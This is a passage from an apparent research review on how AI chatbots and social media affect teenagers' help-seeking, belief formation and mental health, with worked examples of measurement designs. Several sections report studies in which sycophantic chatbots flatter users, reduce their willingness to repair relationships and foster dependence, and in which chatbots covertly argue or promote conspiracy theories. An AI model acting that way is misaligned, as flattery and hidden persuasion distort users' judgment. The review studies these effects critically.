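- Teenagers in greater distress may use both chatbots and doctors, which would be addition.
- Some may have seen a doctor because a chatbot suggested it, which would be referral.
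- Some may have seen a doctor once and then asked a chatbot instead of going back, which would be substitution.

Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show which of these happened. The survey asked about any past use of a chatbot for advice, but only about physician visits in the past six months, so even the order is unknown. It also didn't ask whether people had taken their problems to friends or parents, the people a chatbot seems most likely to replace.

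### What parents can see

Parents' reports are a limited check on what teenagers report, because parents are often unaware of their teenagers' chatbot use. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 51% of American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents were unsure. Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, so teenagers who do this have a reason not to tell their parents.

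Parents can spot some uses of AI companions more easily than others. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts about AI companionship from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums. Emotional support or advice came up in 31% of the teenagers' posts and 19% of the parents', while romantic or sexual use came up in 25% of the teenagers' posts and 36% of the parents'. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice late nights on the phone and explicit messages in a chat log, but that a conversation about a quarrel looks like any other. This is plausible, but the posts did not come from the same families, and parents tend to post after a crisis, which would make alarming uses look more common.

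Parents often miss the underlying problem too. In *Perceived need and barriers to adolescent mental health care*, about a third of adolescents aged 13 to 17 reported needing help, and about a third of parents reported that their child needed it. The adolescent, the parent or both reported a need in 46.5% of families, which implies that only one of them did in roughly half of those families.

Parents are better informants about things they take part in. They usually know about medical appointments and can report whether their child has come to them for advice. Asking both parent and child could also help measure disclosure. If Maya says she told her mother about the quarrel, but her mother remembers only a question about sleep, Maya may have sought help without getting her main point across.

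### Does private advice replace silence or delay human help?

Without a chatbot, some teenagers would ask nobody for help. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, note that more than half of young Americans with mental health needs get no support, and that cost, waiting lists and stigma keep many away. A chatbot lets them ask without another person judging them or stepping in. Schleider and Morris want chatbots to lead people to tested exercises and human care, not to substitute for therapy. They cite a randomised study in which people who received a short online exercise were more than twice as likely to use crisis resources as those who received only a standard crisis-line message. The study did not test a chatbot. Morris runs Koko, an organisation that has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI.

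The main worry is that comfort from a chatbot may delay people in seeking human help. In the Swiss study by Doll and colleagues, the strongest predictor of seeking help was difficulty coping with work and social life, which suggests that people tend to wait until their problems are severe. If a chatbot makes a problem easier to bear without solving it, they might wait longer. Those who do get human help may also keep their chatbot use secret. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 35 of 42 psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support and had been in therapy had not told their therapist. But half of the 42 were no longer in therapy, and some of them may have started using a chatbot only after it ended.

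To test whether chatbots delay human help, researchers could record when each teenager notices a problem and when he or she first tells an adult. They could then compare the share who have told an adult by each week, with and without chatbots. Comparing average waits would be misleading, because the averages leave out teenagers who never tell an adult. Suppose that, of ten teenagers without chatbots, five tell an adult after four weeks and five never do. With chatbots, the same five still tell an adult after four weeks, and three of the others do so after 16. The average wait rises from 4 weeks to 8.5, even though nobody has waited longer and three more teenagers have got help. The share who have told an adult is 50% in both groups at week 4, and by week 16 it is 80% with chatbots and 50% without. If chatbots were delaying human help, the share at week 4 would be lower in the group that had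 them.

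## How can changes in belief formation be measured?

In September, Maya wants her school to ban phones because her best friend does. By March she still wants a ban, but she has read two studies on bans and can explain why other students object. Daniel opposes the ban in September after arguing about it with his father. In March he supports it because a chatbot told him the evidence was clear. A survey that recorded only whether students supported the ban would show a change in Daniel and none in Maya, although Maya's way of forming beliefs has probably improved and Daniel's has probably got worse.

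Months of AI advice could change what teenagers believe without changing how they form beliefs, or the reverse, so researchers need to measure both. How they form beliefs probably matters more in the long run, because they will also use that process on questions that haven't come up yet.

### Teenagers who have no view yet

Persuasion researchers usually measure an opinion, try to change it, and measure it again. For example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. This method requires participants who already have an opinion, which many adolescents don't.

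A 14-year-old who has never heard of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) may rate it 50 out of 100 in a survey. A classmate who has thought about it carefully and can't decide may also choose 50. A third student may pick 80 on a whim in September and 30 in March, which would look like a change of mind. Offering the answer "I haven't thought about this" helps, but researchers then have no initial rating to measure change from for students who choose it.

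Random assignment avoids this problem. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue against people's views on universal basic income. For people with no leaning, they chose the chatbot's side at random. Suppose undecided teenagers who hear the case for a policy average 58 in March, while those who hear the case against it average 44. The chatbot has moved the groups 14 points apart, whatever they thought in September. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a similar test on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI models substantially raised belief when told to argue for the theory and lowered it when told to argue against it. Promoting conspiracy theories to 14-year-olds would be hard to justify,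 but researchers could run the same test on a question such as whether zoos should exist.

Repeated surveys can also show when a view has formed. Suppose a girl rates school uniforms at 70, 72 and 68 in three surveys a month apart, while a boy rates them at 30, 80 and 55. Her answers have a standard deviation of 2 and his have one of 25, which suggests that only her view has settled. For a whole year group, researchers can correlate the answers from one survey with those from the next. If that correlation rises from 0.3 in the autumn to 0.8 in the spring, many students probably formed views in between. Researchers can then compare where views settled among students with and without an AI advisor.

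Stable answers don't prove that a student has thought carefully. A student who repeats a chatbot's answer in every survey is as consistent as one who has worked the question out, and some students may just remember what they put last time. If students with an AI advisor settle on a view weeks earlier than the others, they may have learned faster or stopped looking into the question sooner.

### Watching how teenagers form a view

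Checking sources is one sign of a careful process. Software can log whether a teenager opens the pages that a chatbot cites, which is more reliable than asking her whether she usually does. A chatbot's manner may affect how often users check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which a more conversational chatbot made users less sceptical, even when its information was badly wrong. However, a student who has found a chatbot reliable on chemistry has less reason to check its chemistry, so less checking isn't always worse. Researchers could instead plant a citation that doesn't support the claim and count how many students notice.

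Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used a similar trap in *Tailored to you*. After 992 online participants had spent five days discussing relationships with a chatbot, the researchers asked them to suggest alternative uses for a household object. The AI offered some impossible ideas, and the researchers measured how many of those ideas participants accepted. They had led participants to believe that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The earlier test of how much weight a young person gives to sound and unsound advice works on the same principle.

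Researchers can test whether teenagers consider opposing reasons by asking them for the best objection to one of their beliefs. Teenagers should answer without AI, since a chatbot could write the objection for them, and the people scoring the answers shouldn't know who had an AI advisor.

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong. Researchers often measure it with questionnaires. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility in a three-week trial of Americans. But an adolescent who overrates their judgment may also overrate their humility on a questionnaire. It would be more informative to show them strong evidence against one of their answers and see whether they become less sure of it.

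### The Brier score

The confidence task described earlier uses only averages, so it can't show whether a child knows which answers to doubt. The Brier score can, because it looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The stated probability is how sure the child is of an answer, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A child who always says "50%" scores 0.25.

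Suppose a boy answers five true-or-false questions, is 60% sure of each answer, and gets three right. His score is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) ÷ 5 = 0.24, barely better than guessing. He would get full marks on the confidence task, because his average confidence equals the share he got right. A girl also gets three right, but she is 90% sure of those and only 50% sure of the two she gets wrong. Her score is much better, at (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.5²) ÷ 5 = 0.11, but she would rank below the boy on the confidence task.

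Now suppose that after six months of flattering advice, the boy has learned nothing but is 90% sure of every answer. If he again gets three of five right, his score worsens to (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) ÷ 5 = 0.33. He would get a better score, 0.25, by saying he was 50% sure of each answer.

Learning more facts also improves a student's Brier score, so researchers should report accuracy separately and use questions that the students haven't discussed with the AI. The Brier score can't be used for questions with no agreed answer, such as "Was I wrong to shout at my sister?"

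### Randomising the topics

Researchers can measure changes in the content of students' beliefs by giving every student an AI advisor and randomising which topics they discuss with it. Suppose 400 students each get an advisor for six months, and a computer assigns each student two of four topics. Each topic then has about 200 students assigned to discuss it and about 200 for comparison. Before the study starts, the researchers ask the advisor about each topic many times to see which way its answers lean. All the students rate all four topics from 0 to 100 in September and March. The table gives invented results for how many points the average rating moved towards the advisor's side.

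| Topic | Students who discussed it | Students who did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at 16 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Closing zoos | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| School uniforms | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Less homework | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Opinion moved five points on the topics that students discussed with the chatbot. It also moved two points the same way on topics they hadn't discussed, perhaps because of the news or because the students were six months older. The chatbot therefore accounts for three of the five points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the effect size is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12.

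Because each student discusses some topics with a chatbot and not others, differences in suggestibility between students matter less. The design also doesn't require any student to go without a chatbot, a rule that would be hard to enforce. Some students will ignore their assigned topics or raise the others anyway, so researchers should compare topics by how they were assigned rather than by whether students discussed them.

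The main weakness of this comparison is that discussing one topic may also change beliefs about others. In the first experiment of their 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with AI about a conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by 16.8 points more than a conversation about something neutral did. They also found that participants' average belief in 15 well-known theories fell by about three points, although most had discussed only one theory. If a chatbot's arguments about voting at 16 also changed what students thought about homework, the table would understate the chatbot's influence. A separate group with no advisor would help to show whether this happened.

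This design also can't detect a general change in how students form beliefs. If a chatbot makes students less careful about everything, their judgment will decline equally on the topics they discussed with it and the ones they didn't. To detect that change, researchers have to compare students who have an advisor with students who don't.

Average ratings could also hide the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose half the students rate zoos at 70 and half at 30, and the chatbot agrees with everyone, moving the first group to 78 and the second to 22. The average stays at 50, so researchers should also check whether ratings on discussed topics move further from the midpoint.

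### When a group's views become more alike

A chatbot that gives everyone similar answers could make students' views more alike. Suppose five students rate zoos at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 in September, and at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 in March. Nobody has moved by more than ten points, which could be ordinary wavering, and the average is still 50. But the standard deviation has fallen by a third, from 23.7 to 15.8.

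Five students are far too few to show this reliably. With 200 students in each group and roughly bell-shaped ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations would extend about 14% either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect a fall of a third, but not a fall of 5%. Researchers should compare students who have an AI advisor with similar students who don't, because students give fewer random answers as their views settle, which can reduce the spread even without an advisor.

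Students' reasons may converge even when their ratings don't. A class could split evenly over zoos while everyone on each side gives the same two arguments in nearly the same words. Researchers could look for this by collecting short written explanations and measuring how similar they are. The test should use questions on which well-informed people differ, since convergence on a settled question, such as the age of the Earth, would be good.

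### How long do changed views last?

The studies that followed up with people after conversations with AI involved adults, and most tested only one conversation. The conspiracy study gives the most reason to think the effects last. Participants spent about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the evidence they had given for their theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and among participants in the first experiment it hadn't significantly recovered ten days or two months later.

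*Science*, which published the study, later issued a warning about its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,094 people who had confirmed they were at least 18. The corrected data still show the drop of about 20% and its persistence at two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the study's results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

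Political persuasion seems to fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, and 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers contacted 2,782 online participants again five to ten months after a conversation, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

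About 15% of the effect was therefore left, mostly after ten months. If 40% had survived each month, only about 0.01% would have remained after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, but most of the effect apparently fades early, while a small part lasts much longer. That part could matter for a teenager who returns to the same subject every week, because each conversation might add to it.

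Velez and colleagues came closest to testing such a build-up. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, so the sample excluded adolescents too young to vote. Participants used a chatbot normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one open conversation about the policy. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

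The chatbot quietly raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. This rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings had over twice as many conversations containing these arguments but were no more persuaded. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101, or about 60% of the initial effect, three weeks later.

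These results are only partly reassuring about adolescents. A girl who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend has raised the subject herself and wants an answer. Her conversation is more like the open conversation than a passing mention of economic policy, although the chatbot usually has no instructions to change her mind.

### One conversation with a sycophantic AI

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those with the sycophantic AI then rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being "in the right". They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair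 the relationship.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, but some of the difference may have come from criticism rather than flattery, because the non-sycophantic reply sided with online commenters who had judged the person to be in the wrong. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgments. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more eager to use it again, which could expose them to sycophantic replies repeatedly.

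When people rate themselves as more in the right, what they believe has changed. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 draft also suggests a possible change in how they form beliefs, because the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. But Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people, and found no increase in blaming the other person and no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. The two teams used different comparisons and asked different questions, so both results may be right. Neither result shows whether people still felt the same a month later, or whether a 15-year-old would react like a 38-year-old.

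### When is influence just learning?

An adolescent can change his mind because of a chatbot without losing judgment. If a boy believes that vaccines cause autism, and a chatbot changes his mind by explaining why the evidence is against it, he has learned something. He would have lost some judgment if he had believed the chatbot just as readily when it argued the opposite.

Adults often seem to believe a chatbot whether or not its claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the experiments on uncertain conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. However, instructing the AI to give only accurate information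 made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so what people believe may depend more on the chatbot's instructions than on their own scrutiny.

Teenagers should not be expected to check everything themselves. Most people accept the distance to the Moon on trust, and a 14-year-old can believe her physics teacher without being gullible. Trust is reasonable when it is based on a source's record and what the source could know. A chatbot may have an excellent record on physics, but it has only her account of a quarrel with her sister. A teenager who relies on it for physics but treats its verdict on the quarrel with caution is using good judgment, even if she rarely opens a source.

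After teenagers talk to a chatbot, researchers could tell them how it reached its answer, including any instructions to favour one side, and then ask again what they think. A view based on reasons they have examined should mostly survive, unless those reasons turn out to be false. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the beliefs AI had planted, which suggests that adults can recover from bad advice if someone tells them it was bad. Outside a study, a teenager who has told nobody about the conversation is unlikely to get that correction.

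## What have cohort studies of social media found?

Researchers have followed adolescents' use of social media for much longer than their use of AI advisors, so this work is a good guide to what cohort studies can show. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 studies that tracked children and adolescents over time, with about 360,000 participants according to Dolan's *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (2026). Heavier users of social media tended to have slightly more depressive symptoms later, with a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12). There were too few studies of chatbots to combine.

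The correlation doesn't show that social media causes depression, even though the use came first. Only about a fifth of the results in the review accounted for how participants were doing at the start. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Amy Orben says that most of the studies do not fully rule out reverse causation or confounders.

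### Why heavy and light users are hard to compare

Suppose that at 13, Maya spends four hours a day on social media and Daniel spends half an hour, and her mood is lower than his. Social media may be the reason, but Maya may also naturally worry more, or have parents who argue. Such differences can last for years, so if researchers return when both are 14, Maya's mood will probably still be lower, and her heavy use at 13 will seem to have predicted it.

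An older method, the cross-lagged panel model, predicts each person's mood from their mood and social media use a year earlier. But one survey is only a rough guide to someone's usual mood. If Maya answered the first survey in a good week, her return to her usual mood a year later could look like an effect of her four hours a day on social media.

*Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, explains that the older model mixes differences between people with changes within a person, which can point in opposite directions. For example, teenagers who see a counsellor are probably unhappier on average than those who don't, yet each may feel better after a month with more sessions than usual.

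### How the within-person model works

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model compares Maya with herself. Hamaker and colleagues developed it, according to *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*. It first splits every score into three parts, as *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* sets out:

Hours of use = group average that year + person's stable difference + temporary deviation

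Low mood = group average that year + person's stable difference + temporary deviation

The stable difference, called the "random intercept", is how far someone usually is above or below the group average. The table gives invented figures for Maya, who usually spends an hour a day more on social media than the average for her year group and scores two points higher on a scale of low mood.

| | Age 12 | Age 13 | Age 14 |
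|---|---|---|---|
| Group average, hours a day | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Maya's hours a day | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Her deviation in use | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Group average, low mood | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Maya's low mood | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Her deviation in low mood | −1 | 0 | +1 |

At 13, for example, Maya's deviation in use is 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 hour. The second step uses only the deviations:

Mood deviation next year = (a × mood deviation this year) + (b × use deviation this year) + new influences

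Use deviation next year = (c × use deviation this year) + (d × mood deviation this year) + new influences

The numbers a and c measure how much of a deviation carries over to the next year. The "cross-lagged" numbers are b and d. If b is above zero, people tend to have lower mood a year after using social media more than they usually do. If d is above zero, they tend to use it more a year after a spell of low mood.

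Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. Maya's predicted mood deviation at 14 is then (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. Her actual deviation was 1, so new influences account for the other 0.5. Researchers estimate b and everyone's stable differences from the whole sample, because one girl's data isn't enough to estimate b. They need at least three surveys, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* notes, because two can't separate a lasting difference from a deviation that persists.

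The model removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as Maya's temperament, as long as their influence stays the same too. Events such as her best friend moving away could still make b too high.

Published studies usually give b in standardised form, as β. A β of 0.07 means that when people's use is one standard deviation above their own usual level, their symptoms a year later are 0.07 standard deviations above their usual level.

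### Two large studies that disagree

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to 11,876 American children aged 9 or 10 at the start. In four yearly surveys, the children reported their time on social media and a caregiver rated their depressive symptoms. Average use rose from about 7 to 73 minutes a day.

Using social media more than usual predicted more depressive symptoms a year later, with a β of 0.07 from the second survey to the third (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12) and 0.09 from the third to the fourth (0.04 to 0.14). From the first survey to the second, β was 0.03 and not distinguishable from zero, perhaps because few children used social media much at that age. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use in any year, which counts against the idea that children turned to social media because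 they were depressed. They might still have done so within days or weeks, which a yearly survey would miss.

These effects are small. A β of 0.09 corresponds to at most about 0.23 points on a symptom score with a standard deviation of 2.5. The researchers changed how they asked about use halfway through the study, from broad categories to exact hours, and had to transform the answers to compare them.

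The English study, *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence that social media use affects pupils' worry or low mood. It used #BeeWell, a yearly survey of school pupils in Greater Manchester. It covered 25,629 pupils, who were 12 or 13 in the first survey and 14 or 15 in the third, according to Cheng and Humphrey's *New large study finds little evidence* (2026). The pupils themselves reported both their hours on social media and their symptoms.

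In the first survey, girls who used social media more had more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.24. But a rise in a girl's use above her own usual level did not predict her symptoms a year later (β = −0.006). For boys, β was −0.034 for the first year and −0.001 for the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The girls' result is fairly precise, since even at the top of the confidence interval, one extra step on the survey's hourly scale would predict a rise of only about 0.014 standard deviations. Symptoms did not predict later use either.

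The two studies also had different results for stable differences between adolescents. In the English study, the correlation between adolescents' usual social media use and their usual level of symptoms was 0.27 for girls and 0.12 for boys. In the American study, it was −0.01. A simple comparison of heavy and light users in the English study would therefore have suggested harm, although the within-person model found none.

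Age may explain some of the disagreement, since the American children were about three years younger when the surveys began. The choice of rater may also have contributed. Parents rated the American children's symptoms, while the English pupils rated their own, and a parent who sees a child on the phone all evening may be quicker to describe that child as withdrawn. The apps had also changed between 2016, when the American surveys began, and 2021, when the English ones did.

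Smaller within-person studies have not settled the question. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents between ages 13 and 19 and found the reverse of the American pattern. Depressive symptoms predicted slightly more active social media use later, but active use didn't predict symptoms. Nagata and colleagues describe a Dutch study of adolescents aged about 13, in which problematic use predicted worse mental health a year later but frequent use did not. That is a reason to measure problematic use of AI advisors separately from frequent use. Researchers dispute whether the within-person model is the right one and whether effects this small matter.

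### Are some ages more sensitive?

An average across adolescence could hide a larger effect at certain ages. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) looked for such an effect in 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21, who took part in up to seven yearly surveys between 2011 and 2018. The study used the within-person model but let the effect of social media differ by age and sex. The outcome was a single rating of life satisfaction from 1 to 7.

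Using social media more than usual predicted lower satisfaction a year later for girls at ages 11 to 13, for boys at 14 and 15, and for both sexes at 19. Among the younger girls, the largest effect was at age 12, when using social media one category more than usual (for example, one to three hours a day instead of less than one) predicted a fall of 0.14 points. At most other ages, the estimates were close to zero. Lower satisfaction also predicted slightly more use a year later, at all ages.

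The exact ages of the windows are uncertain. The estimate for girls was −0.08 at 13 and −0.04 at 14, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the data don't show that girls become less sensitive at 14. Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Orben and colleagues estimated 22 effects, one for each sex at each age from 10 to 20, and seven were statistically significant, when chance would produce about one. They suggest that puberty, which starts sooner in girls, could explain the earlier windows and that leaving home could explain the later one, but they had no data on either. The #BeeWell study found no effect on girls from about age 12 to 13, inside the supposed window, but it measured symptoms rather than life satisfaction.

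Orben and colleagues also list the conditions under which their estimates would show cause and effect. No unmeasured influence that changes over time could affect both use and satisfaction, and the model would have to account fully for any that stay constant. People would have to report their use and satisfaction without error. A year would have to be the right gap between surveys, and each extra step of use would need to have the same effect. These conditions are demanding. Participants estimated their own hours, and the earlier surveys asked about sites "such as Bebo, Facebook or MySpace".

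### Estimating risk if everyone used social media more

A government considering an age limit might want to know how many more adolescents would be depressed if they all used social media heavily. Researchers can estimate this with regression standardisation, also called g-computation, if they have measured the important confounders. The within-person model doesn't estimate it directly.

Suppose bullying is the only confounder, and bullied teenagers use social media more. The table shows invented risks of high depressive symptoms a year later.

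| | Share of teenagers | Risk with under 1 hour a day | Risk with over 2 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullied | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Not bullied | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| Whole group | 100% | 18% | 24% |

The last row shows the risk if every teenager spent the same amount of time on social media. With over two hours, it is (0.4 × 36) + (0.6 × 16) = 24%, and with under one hour it is 18%, a difference of 6 percentage points. Comparing actual heavy and light users would give a much larger difference. If 30 of 40 heavy users were bullied but only 10 of 60 light users were, their risks would be 31% and about 13%, a difference of about 18 percentage points.

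With many confounders, a table like this would have too many rows, so researchers use a regression to predict each person's risk. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, did this for 1,195 young people in Melbourne. They looked at social media use in each year from ages 12 to 18 and mental health a year later. The confounders included sex, neighbourhood wealth, and the previous year's depression, anxiety, bullying, parental support, sleep and social media use. They predicted everyone's risk three times, first as if everyone used social media for under one hour a day, then for one to two hours, then for over two hours, and compared the average risks.

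The risk of high depressive symptoms was 6.3 percentage points higher with over two hours of social media use than with under one hour (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The published figures imply a rise from roughly 22% to 28%. Almost all of the increase occurred above two hours, since the risk was 5.6 points higher with over two hours than with one to two. The estimates were largest at ages 12 and 13, with increases of 10.8 points for girls (2.7 to 18.9) and 7.2 for boys (0.7 to 13.7), and were roughly half as large at later ages. The intervals for the youngest are wide, so the true difference between ages could be much smaller.

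The method can adjust only for confounders that researchers measured, and these did not include events such as a friend moving away. The regression must also correctly describe how use and the confounders combine to affect risk. Few older participants used no social media, so Vijayakumar and colleagues grouped these non-users with participants who used it for up to an hour. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a ban worked completely.

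Missing data are another weakness. Of the 1,195 participants, 79% were missing some data from the 11 yearly surveys. The researchers used the available answers to fill the gaps with plausible values, repeated this 80 times and combined the results. This works if the recorded answers explain why the others are missing. It can fail if, for instance, a boy skips a survey because he has just become depressed and his earlier answers gave no sign of it. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened.

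### What daily surveys add

Yearly surveys can miss effects that come and go within days. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) gave 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 a short questionnaire every evening for 100 days. On days when they spent longer than usual on social media, they felt slightly less happy (β = −0.08), less satisfied with themselves (−0.09) and less close to their friends (−0.06).

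The totals hid differences between apps. More time on TikTok, YouTube or Instagram was associated with lower scores on all three questions, while more time on WhatsApp (0.17) or Snapchat (0.09) was associated with feeling closer to friends. Total hours spent with AI advisors could be misleading for the same reason.

Van der Wal and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each adolescent. For about 60%, it was negative on at least two of the three outcomes and positive on none. This counts even small effects as negative (any β below −0.05). An estimate based only on one adolescent's roughly 92 daily questionnaires could easily be off by 0.1. The statistical model reduces this error by also using data from the other participants, but some adolescents were probably still misclassified. The effects may also change over time. *Changing or stable?* compared the same adolescents in two studies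 and found that the effect on a person's friendship closeness in the first barely predicted the effect in the second (a correlation of 0.05).

The diary study compared use and feelings on the same day, so it can't show which came first. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* (Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by surveying 154 Canadians aged 12 to 15 four times a day for two weeks. Browsing social media, but not posting, predicted slightly stronger negative emotions a few hours later, even after the researchers accounted for how the adolescents had felt before.

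A yearly study could miss an effect that fades by the next morning, and a daily study could miss effects of AI advice that build up over months. A study of AI advisors may therefore need short bursts of daily questions, repeated several times over a year or more.

### Which of these outcomes concern judgment?

Most cohort studies of social media measure only mental health. They track depressive symptoms, anxiety, self-harm, life satisfaction and daily happiness, which show how adolescents feel, but not whether they examine their reasons, whom they ask for help or how they form beliefs. Mood and judgment could change in opposite directions if, for example, a girl became happier while letting a chatbot make all her decisions.

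A few outcomes are more closely related to judgment. Feeling close to friends probably makes it easier to ask them for help, although it doesn't show that anyone did. In the review by Teague and colleagues, heavier social media use was associated with slightly lower school achievement (−0.07), and playing video games with slightly better attention and executive functioning (0.10), which includes planning and self-control. These skills help people make good decisions, but someone can plan carefully and still accept bad advice. Studies of decision-making were eligible for the review, but it found no other links with cognitive skills.

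*Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health*, which reviewed 267 longitudinal studies of people under 25, found that most of the health outcomes studied concerned digital addiction and mental health, particularly anxiety and depression. Teague told Dolan that hardly anyone had rigorously studied creativity, empathy or imagination in this way.

Some of these studies collected data more closely related to judgment. The Dutch researchers measured how clear and stable the adolescents' views of themselves were, using statements such as "My beliefs about myself seem to change very frequently". But they asked only once, before the diary began, so they couldn't see whether social media changed the answers. The Canadian researchers asked at every prompt what support the adolescents had sought for a negative emotion, online or in person, but analyzed only device use and the strength of the emotion.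 Researchers could add AI to this question as a possible source of support, to see whether adolescents ask people for help less often after using a chatbot more than usual.

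## Why do researchers disagree about the social-media evidence?

Researchers who disagree about social media often use the same surveys. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his coauthor Rausch argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations. Others, including Amy Orben, think the effects are too small or too uncertain to support that claim. Some of their disputes come from choices that researchers studying AI advisors could make differently.

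### How the choice of analysis changes the answer

The Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000, asked 13- to 15-year-olds five questions about technology and 24 about how they felt. It also asked caregivers 25 questions about the children. A researcher can relate any of the technology questions to any combination of the well-being questions, with or without adjusting for factors such as family income. In *Improving Transparency*, Orben counted more than 600 million defensible ways to run this analysis.

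A specification-curve analysis runs all of these combinations, or a large sample of them, and ranks the results from most negative to most positive. The researcher then reports the median, so nobody can pick the result that suits them. Orben and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski did this in 2019 with three surveys totaling 355,358 British and American adolescents, most of them aged 12 to 18. They compared different adolescents at a single point in time. Those who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. In one American survey, the link was only a little stronger than that between well-being and eating potatoes.

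Results vary a lot around the median. The table shows how the median for the British survey changes when only some of the analyses are included. A negative β means that heavier users had lower well-being.

| Analyses included | Median β |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Electronic games only | 0.013 |
| Well-being reported by adolescents | −0.046 |
| Well-being reported by caregivers | about 0 |
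| Without controls | −0.068 |
| With controls | −0.005 |

Haidt, the psychologist Jean Twenge and two co-authors later reran the analysis on the same three surveys. After reproducing the original results, they separated social media from television and girls from boys, dropped some of the controls, and kept the scale with the most questions from dominating the median. For girls and social media, the median β then ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, a stronger link than the one between mental health and binge drinking.

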